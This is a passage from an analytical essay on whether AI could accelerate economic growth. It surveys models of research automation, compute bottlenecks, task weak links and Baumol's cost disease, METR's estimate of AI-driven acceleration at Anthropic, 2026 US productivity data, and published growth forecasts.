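The second route is through research. In the theory described earlier, long-run growth is limited by population growth and by β, the speed at which ideas get harder to find. AI could remove the first limit, because people can copy software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the number of AI researchers as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A program that needs half as much computing power then provides twice as many researchers on the same chips. Leaving out duplicated work, this gives:

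growth of efficiency = constant × computing power × efficiency^(1 − β)

If β is below one, progress in software speeds up without any new chips. If β is above one, each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress slows down, even though AI does all the work. Progress would slow down at Charles Jones's estimate of 3 for the whole American economy and speed up at his estimate of 0.2 for computer chips.

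Software seems to be close to the threshold for sustained acceleration, which is crossed when each doubling of research produces more than one doubling of efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Central estimates from other studies run from about 0.8 to 4, so it is not yet clear whether software is above or below the threshold.

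More efficient AI is not enough to sustain the acceleration if people still have to do essential parts of the research. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over new research tasks quickly. He measures this by the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In his model, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The share of work that needs people never reaches zero, but the acceleration can sustain itself if that share shrinks fast enough.

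Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency is the quantity researchers know least about, and learning its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

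In some models of this feedback, capability becomes infinite on a definite date, as output does in Roodman's model. Ord shows that this happens only because the models assume instant feedback. If designing, training and testing each new AI system takes a fixed time, however short, capability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how much better each generation is. Progress could still be faster than exponential, though Ord expects some limit would eventually stop it.

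If software became a thousand times as efficient within two years and then stopped improving, the economy would gain a vast supply of cheap AI workers. This alone would raise output but not its long-run growth rate. Growth would stay high only if those workers kept producing new ideas in other fields, or if they removed the need for human labour in production.

### From better AI to faster economic growth

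Aghion and colleagues also ask under what conditions automation could make growth in the whole economy explode. The answer is easiest to see in a simple model of the kind they use. Suppose machines do a share *m* of research and a share *a* of production, with an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. The stock of ideas here means total factor productivity. Growth then accelerates if:

m ÷ (1 − a) > β

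A 1% gain in productivity eventually raises output, and with it the number of machines, by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) percent. Some of the extra machines do research, and the extra research has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β at 3 and machines doing a third of production, even fully automating research gives only 1.5 on the left-hand side. For growth to accelerate, machines would also have to do more than two thirds of production. This helps explain why Trammell and Korinek think automating research may not transform growth by itself.

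The calculation treats research machines as ordinary equipment, so it leaves out the rapid improvement of AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it by modelling several fields of research that help one another. Better chips help researchers improve AI software, for instance, and better software helps engineers design chips. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

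Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can therefore do so together. Suppose each doubling of past AI research produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Neither is enough alone, but the supply of AI research depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it grows by 1.2 doublings for each doubling of past research, and progress accelerates.

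In the paper's simulation, which takes its inputs from recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. It is surprising that so little automation outside software is enough, given how demanding the simple condition above is. The likely reason is that recent trends put software near or above the point where it can sustain its own acceleration. That point is uncertain, so the result is uncertain too. Ord's objection about the length of the feedback loop also applies here, most strongly to new chip factories, which take years to build. The simulation is therefore good evidence that automation of one small industry could in principle spread to the whole economy, but weak evidence about how long that would take.

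### How far had research automation come by late 2026?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

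The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusions.

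If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If thinking and computing power matter equally, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

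Other measures point to rapid automation but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, less than outsiders had usually estimated. If better algorithms are the main source of progress, automating the search for them could have a large effect. But Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the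 most important resource for AI research.

None of this shows that the world economy will grow faster. A one-time doubling in the pace of research would fade, like the boost from the new instrument described earlier. For the faster pace to last, AI would have to keep raising the amount of research. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. That gives the theory some support, but the finding covers only a short period at one company.

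AI research is also unusually easy for AI to automate, because the work consists largely of writing and running code. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A chemist who gets a hundred good ideas from an AI system still has to make and test the compounds. Software could therefore progress faster for years while medicine and construction, which make up far more of the economy, continue at their ordinary pace.

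### Research needs experiments as well as thought

Many people doubt that AI research can accelerate much, because AI can multiply the number of researchers but not the computers on which they test their ideas. The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats as the central question. If the elasticity is above one, enough thought can make up for a lack of experiments, but if it is below one, a fixed amount of computing power limits the pace of progress. With an elasticity of 0.5 and two equally important inputs, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace.

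According to Tadepalli, the paper's estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If staff really get 12 times as much done with the same computing power, algorithms should improve 3.5 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is one, but only 1.8 times as fast if it is 0.5. Cotra's estimate of two to three times lies between these results, so the acceleration so far is compatible with either elasticity.

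However, Anthropic's computing power for research also grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers. In the model he uses, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power is fixed, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too. Once he allows for such purchases, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

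The lower figure need not mean that AI caused less of the acceleration. If AI made the extra computers worth buying, it also caused the part of the acceleration that came from them, just as inventions prompted some of the investment in Britain's Industrial Revolution. But the lower figure does mean that the acceleration could slow if the supply of computers stopped growing.

People who expect rapid acceleration reply that more efficient software lets many experiments run on less computing power, and that better researchers can choose more informative experiments. Some improvements work only in very large models, though, so small experiments would miss them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that past progress therefore overstates what AI could achieve with a fixed stock of computers. He thinks the overstatement is small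 because companies probably measure the benefit of new algorithms every few months, before computing power has grown much. This is a guess about how companies work, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

More researchers also help only if they can work on different things at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That is hard to believe when AI could add millions of researchers, since some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Even so, the article concludes that automating research would probably lead to an explosion in technology.

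### Would AI be acting alone?

Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips that run the programs used to design better chips. But people did most of the work at each step, so the number of people limited how fast the technology could improve. AI could be different if it did a growing share of that work.

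Automated research would still need physical equipment. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production, the loop judged most likely to keep accelerating, depends most on factories, machine tools and electricity, and is also the slowest to get going.

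Automating production would require robots as well as software, since software alone can write a contract but can't lay bricks or repair a pipe. Rapid growth would also need a great deal of energy. An economy that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large after 20 years. Even if the energy needed per unit of output fell by 2% a year, energy use would rise about 26-fold over that period.

AI would therefore not be enough to raise the growth rate in every society, since it would do little in one without chips, power or robots. It could still trigger faster growth in countries that have them, and unlike steam, it might help design and build more of whatever is scarce. Growth accounting could easily miss AI's role. If full automation let a higher investment rate raise growth from 3% to 7%, with machines no better than before, standard accounts would attribute all of the growth to capital and none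 to total factor productivity. Crafts's method for steam, applied to AI, would count the growth from robots and data centres as AI's contribution, but not the growth from ordinary buildings and power stations that people built because AI made them worthwhile.

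## How much would tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back?

Weak links are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output, however good the other tasks become. Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, though someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Labour would no longer limit growth if AI could do every task, but if people still had to do a few essential ones, AI might make the world much richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers weak links the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

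### What if AI became infinitely good at some tasks?

Weak links matter when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *s*, is below one. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and software becomes 10% cheaper relative to everything else. People then use only about 5% more of it relative to everything else, so software's share of spending falls. As software keeps getting cheaper, that share approaches zero and further improvements add almost nothing to output.

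Software makes up about 2% of American output. If we count today's quantities as one, an elasticity of 0.5 gives:

1 ÷ output = 0.02 ÷ software + 0.98 ÷ everything else

Doubling the amount of software raises output by 1%. An infinite amount raises it by only 2%, because the other inputs to production stay the same and limit output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If machines become infinitely good at tasks worth a share *c* of output, then:

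output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − *c*))^(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

Their second example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. They assume it earns half of labour's income, or a third of output. With *s* at 0.3, automating this work infinitely well raises output by about 19%, or roughly nine years of growth at the usual 2% a year.

This result depends heavily on the elasticity. It also depends on the assumption that the output of all the other tasks stays the same, so the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If they moved to those other tasks and were as productive there as the workers and equipment already in place, those tasks would produce 50% more. The last column of the table includes this extra gain.

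| Elasticity | Infinitely good software (2% of output) | Infinitely good automation of a third of output | The same, if displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

The last column is an upper limit, because people who change jobs, say from accountant to electrician, may do the new job poorly. The 19% figure is best understood as the gain before anyone changes jobs.

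There is reasonable evidence that the elasticity between tasks is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates also reflect businesses switching tasks from people to machines. Computers provide more direct evidence. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if the elasticity were below one, although the data predate most of the spending on AI data centres.

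### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links can also slow growth over time. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it ever did, while factories need fewer workers for the same output. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards sectors where productivity improves slowly, and growth in the whole economy slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

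For example, suppose machines and people each do tasks that account for half of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between the two sets of tasks is 0.5. If output grows by 10% a year in the machines' tasks and by 0.5% in the people's, total output grows by about 5% a year at first. After 30 years, the machines' tasks make up only 6% of spending and growth has fallen to about 1% a year.

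If AI became infinitely good at tasks worth 95% of output but could never do the rest, the formula implies that output would rise 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Spread over 30 years, that rise would add more than four percentage points to annual growth. It is a level effect, however, so growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation?

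Jones and Tonetti use the same model to explain American productivity growth since 1950. In the model, businesses give a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people do:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

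From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They also estimate that all sources of growth other than better machines, including people getting better at their tasks, together contributed at most −0.1% a year. On these estimates, better machines explain essentially all the growth.

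They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and better machines would have stopped mattering. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened.

To do this, they had to know how many tasks businesses had automated and when, which no official statistics record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year.

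The 87% figure is only as reliable as those answers. If the true automation rate was half what the chatbot reported, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation mattered much. The elasticity matters less, since lowering it to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%. The estimate has also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

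Even if the number is right, no single technology accounts for it. Tractors, machine tools and computers took over different tasks at different times, and productivity growth depended on a continuing supply of new technologies like these. This supports the view that inventions such as electricity kept American growth near 2% rather than raising it. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if businesses could not use them for new tasks, although inventors would have had less reason to improve them.

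### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people only slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as in production, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for the modern American economy (β = 3, in the notation used earlier).

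If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. For about 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do everything or people will always have to do 3% of the tasks.

In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth never becomes infinite and eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

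The dates in the fast simulation are too early, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend. The result is better read as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. Such a shift in how machines improve would be huge. Even in the software industry, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved only 3.8 percentage points a year faster than people between 1987 and 2017, about the same as in business generally.

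Jones and Tonetti labelled these March results preliminary, and they released a newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November.

### Does the speed of automation matter more than the elasticity?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor replied to a draft of the paper in July 2026. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be caring for dementia patients, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens several decades from now. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030, and therefore expects AI to outperform people by about then at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

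A rough formula in the paper lets us compare the two factors. It measures how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other:

feedback = (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ growth of total output

This calculation applies when the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above one and settles at a steady rate if it is below one. The table uses the paper's figures of 0.5% for the improvement of people and 3% for output growth.

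| Automation rate | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (all business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% a year (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.65 has the same effect as doubling the automation rate. At the historical automation rate, the model is so close to the threshold that a modest change in the elasticity determines whether growth ever explodes. The exact calculation gives 0.95 for an elasticity of 0.3, which implies that growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

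But the elasticity has less influence on growth this century. With a feedback of 1.3 and growth starting at 2%, another approximation in the paper implies an explosion more than 160 years away. Even 160 years is probably too short, because the same approximation gives 23 years for the fast simulation, compared with about 40 in the full model. An explosion within a few decades would require much faster automation, almost regardless of the elasticity.

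Bayesian Investor is right on this point, but automation would have to be much faster than it has been. By the chatbot's estimate, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. Reducing that to 1% in ten years would mean automating about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, 15 times the historical rate. The blog's main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Those are mostly computer tasks, and applying the trend to physical work is a guess.

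The elasticity would also still matter. Bayesian Investor expects energy and other physical constraints to replace labour as the weak links, and the same formula would apply to them. These constraints might be easier to overcome, since machines can build power stations, but they would still hold growth back.

Coey's objections, written in March about an earlier draft, are mostly about what the model leaves out. He expects inventors to concentrate on the tasks that hold output back, whereas in the model each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. This is a fair criticism, but the historical automation rate already reflects such incentives, because businesses have always had reason to automate expensive work. These incentives would speed up automation only if they became stronger, as they might when most spending goes on the few tasks left to people.

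Coey also points out that the model has no separate feedback from better AI to AI research, and that AI might change how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they got harder to find slightly more slowly, with a β of 2.8 instead of 3, the slow simulation would pass the threshold. Even at a β of 2, however, the approximation puts the explosion more than a century away. A strong feedback within AI research could bring it much closer, as in the model by Davidson and colleagues discussed earlier.

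He also suggests adding digital workers to the model. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they can do, so a digital worker is just a very good machine. Its effect on growth depends on how many tasks it can do and how soon.

Coey's strongest point may be that AI could make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year. They chose this figure by judgement, partly because a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950. But a nurse or electrician working with an AI assistant might improve much faster. If people improved by 1.5% a year, the feedback in the slow simulation would rise from about 1.0 to 1.3. In an economy where some tasks always needed people, growth would also settle at 1.5% rather than 0.5%, which is still slower than today's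 2%.

### What would double-digit growth require?

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that standard theory allows growth to explode too. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. One reason is how much the economy would have to expand. Growth of 4.7% a year is enough to double an economy in 15 years, and growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large.

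They argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold at the same time. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Someone has to buy the output, and businesses have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value. Finally, AI has to automate research and thereby make technology advance explosively.

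**Economy-wide automation.** If automation is fast, growth could pass 10% a year well before AI does everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. Epoch AI, a research organization, built a model in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The speed of automation and workers changing jobs could explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the 19% total gain calculated above. If automating a third of the economy raised output by 78% and took only three years, growth would average about 21% a year. It would then fall back unless automation continued.

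So AI would not have to automate as much of the economy as the assumption requires, but it would still have to do so far faster than past experience suggests. Automating almost half of cognitive work in four years means automating roughly 15% of what remains each year, about nine times the historical rate for all tasks. American factories took some 40 years to make good use of electricity.

Growth also depends on how much people keep spending on automated goods, which is Baumol's cost disease seen from the buyer's side. Moll and Imas expect people to go on spending on things that AI cannot fully produce, including work in messy jobs, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and everything else by 1%. Total growth reaches 10% only while automated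 goods make up at least 31% of spending. If their share falls to 15%, growth is about 5%.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered production bottlenecks among nine objections to explosive growth and concluded that none of them decisively ruled it out. One could accept that conclusion and still think bottlenecks will probably prevent explosive growth. A better answer to the bottleneck objection is that spending includes investment. If people put much of their income into robots, chips and power stations, automated goods could keep a large share of spending even if consumers mostly wanted human care and live sport.

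**Buyers and investment.** If machines do most of the work, wages may shrink, leaving workers with less to spend on what the machines make. But the income then goes to the machines' owners, who can spend or invest it. Output goes unsold only if the owners want to save more than businesses want to invest.

Growth in an automated economy depends on how much of its output people put into new machines, and high investment can't be taken for granted. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the gap between those two growth rates depends on how saving responds. But Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that if investment takes a larger share of output, the consumer market shrinks, which could reduce the returns that pay for further AI innovation.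 Giving more income to people who spend it would support that market but leave less for building machines. No one yet knows how strongly a smaller consumer market would affect those returns.

When tasks are weak links, failures reduce output much more than successes raise it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's calculation that a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1% of output adds less than 1%, while making the same tasks ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68%. The size of the loss is very uncertain because it depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The 68% figure assumes an elasticity of 0.2, and the loss would be 39% at 0.3 and only 8% at 0.5.

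Real failures are usually brief, and people find ways around them. When Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance broke down in November 2026, crews switched to manual methods and more than 1,000 flights were late, but most presumably still flew. An attack lowers the level of output for as long as the damage lasts. It would lower growth for longer only if attacks kept getting worse or made businesses afraid to automate. Neely warns that manual skills fade as automation succeeds, which would make later failures harder to work around. This objection has no good answer yet, since AI can help defenders as well as attackers.

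It is uncertain whether automated research can sustain its own acceleration (see the previous section), but double-digit growth might not require it to. If machines could do every task and were cheap enough, the economy could grow that fast without further technical progress. Conversely, in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automated software research leads to explosive technology growth with very little automation elsewhere.

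Moll and Imas are therefore too strict in saying that all five assumptions must hold, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But both exceptions are demanding, since one requires cheap machines that can do everything, and the other requires AI research to keep speeding itself up and its effects to spread quickly to the rest of the economy.

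## What do the data and forecasts show at the end of 2026?

AI has not yet clearly raised economic growth in the United States or the world. Americans are building data centres fast enough to affect output, but the gains from using AI are still too small to identify in national statistics. Most forecasts are compatible with this, including a scenario in which American growth passes 15% a year by 2030.

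### American growth in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or 1.1% over the three months, up from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Quarterly growth is erratic, and the annual rate was only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Statisticians first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.4%. They raised their estimate of investment mainly because of new price data for software (IANS, 2026, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*). The total revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than the annual boost to growth that many economists expect from AI.

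Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI makes work more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised this to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

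Much of the recovery probably has causes other than AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a measure of output per hour that adjusts for how hard businesses run their workers and machines. It was only 0.2% higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

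Both assessments predate the strong third quarter of 2026. Output per hour in non-financial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year to that quarter, which may be an early sign of a larger change. But it fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, and one year's figures for a single sector are weak evidence either way.

### Building data centres and using AI

Construction adds to growth only while it is increasing. Suppose a country raises its spending on data centres from 1% to 2% of output in one year and buys everything at home. This adds about one percentage point to growth that year. If spending then stays at 2% of output, the extra growth disappears, even though the country is building twice as much. If spending falls back to 1%, the drop subtracts about a point from growth. Importing chips reduces the effect, because national accounts subtract imports when calculating output.

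Data centres can keep raising output only if other businesses become more productive by using them. So far, most American businesses use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than their companies' measured results showed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* that in March Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity in the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

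A rough calculation shows why even real gains would be hard to see. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up 14% of work, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work. If AI made that work 35% to 57% more productive, as they assume, total factor productivity would have risen by only about 0.3%, which the American economy normally gains in about four months.

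This figure is hard to check against official statistics because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. The main estimates in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* suggest that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when industries began to use AI widely.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026 despite the AI boom, then recover to 3.4% in 2027, according to the Associated Press. IMF economists think the boom is offsetting some of the damage from a 41% rise in oil prices, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI has no effect. But the gains are unevenly spread. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Global growth has also become more concentrated, with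 95% of it coming from 32 countries, down from 54 in April (Fortune, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026).

### One formula, two very different answers

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is about a tenth of the one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published in the same year, 2024. Both used this formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

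The table, based on the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares their inputs with those in the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic: modest | Anthropic: substantial | Anthropic: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
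| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total productivity gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Years to achieve it | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain in points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

(Anthropic's cost savings are converted from logarithms, so those columns do not multiply out exactly.)

Differences in three inputs together explain the tenfold gap. Compared with Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI could affect three times as many tasks, that businesses will find it worth using in 2.2 times the share of those tasks, and that it saves 1.5 times as much. Changing only the first input to match theirs would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 to about 0.2 points a year.

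Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6% of all work within ten years. That now looks low, because the mid-2026 estimate of use is already just under a third of that figure. His estimate of the cost saving is harder to judge, though he thinks it may be too high because early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Frey adds that people have to check what AI produces. He cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, but they were using tools from early 2025. METR's later evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up such work considerably. The burden of checking probably matters more in fields such as law, where mistakes are expensive and harder to detect.

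Even if Aghion and Bunel are right, the 6.8% is only a level effect, because the formula leaves out any effect of AI on the discovery of new ideas.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, American output grows by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% respectively in the year to January 2030. These are logarithmic rates, so 15.4% corresponds to ordinary growth of 16.6%. By that month, output is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, so the scenarios show what different assumptions imply rather than what Anthropic expects.

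Output rises much more than productivity in the extreme scenario because the economy also adds 56% more capital. If capital were harder to expand, with a supply elasticity of 1 instead of 3, output would be only 21% higher.

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, so the 15.4% growth comes almost entirely from AI taking over existing work. That growth would fade once little cognitive work was left to automate, unless AI kept getting better at its tasks or machines took over physical work too. Korinek and colleagues say their model probably understates the effect of research because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

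Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in making AI seem economically important. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, which published some of the earlier forecasts, also have clients interested in AI. These interests are a good reason to examine the companies' assumptions, but not to dismiss their results. Anthropic's extreme scenario also includes unemployment of nearly 18% among cognitive workers, which is unlikely to help it sell AI.

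### What do forecasters expect?

Most published forecasts are far below the extreme scenario. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them. In ten, AI adds at most 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and in two it adds 2.5 to 2.8 points. The other two forecast total growth of about 18% and 30% a year, using models in which AI eventually does all or nearly all tasks.

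The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's model of the world economy. Its developers consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next decade.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group, even among AI company employees, was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% to 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

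The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance and predicted growth of only 3.5% if it happened. The median growth forecast among all the experts was about 4%.

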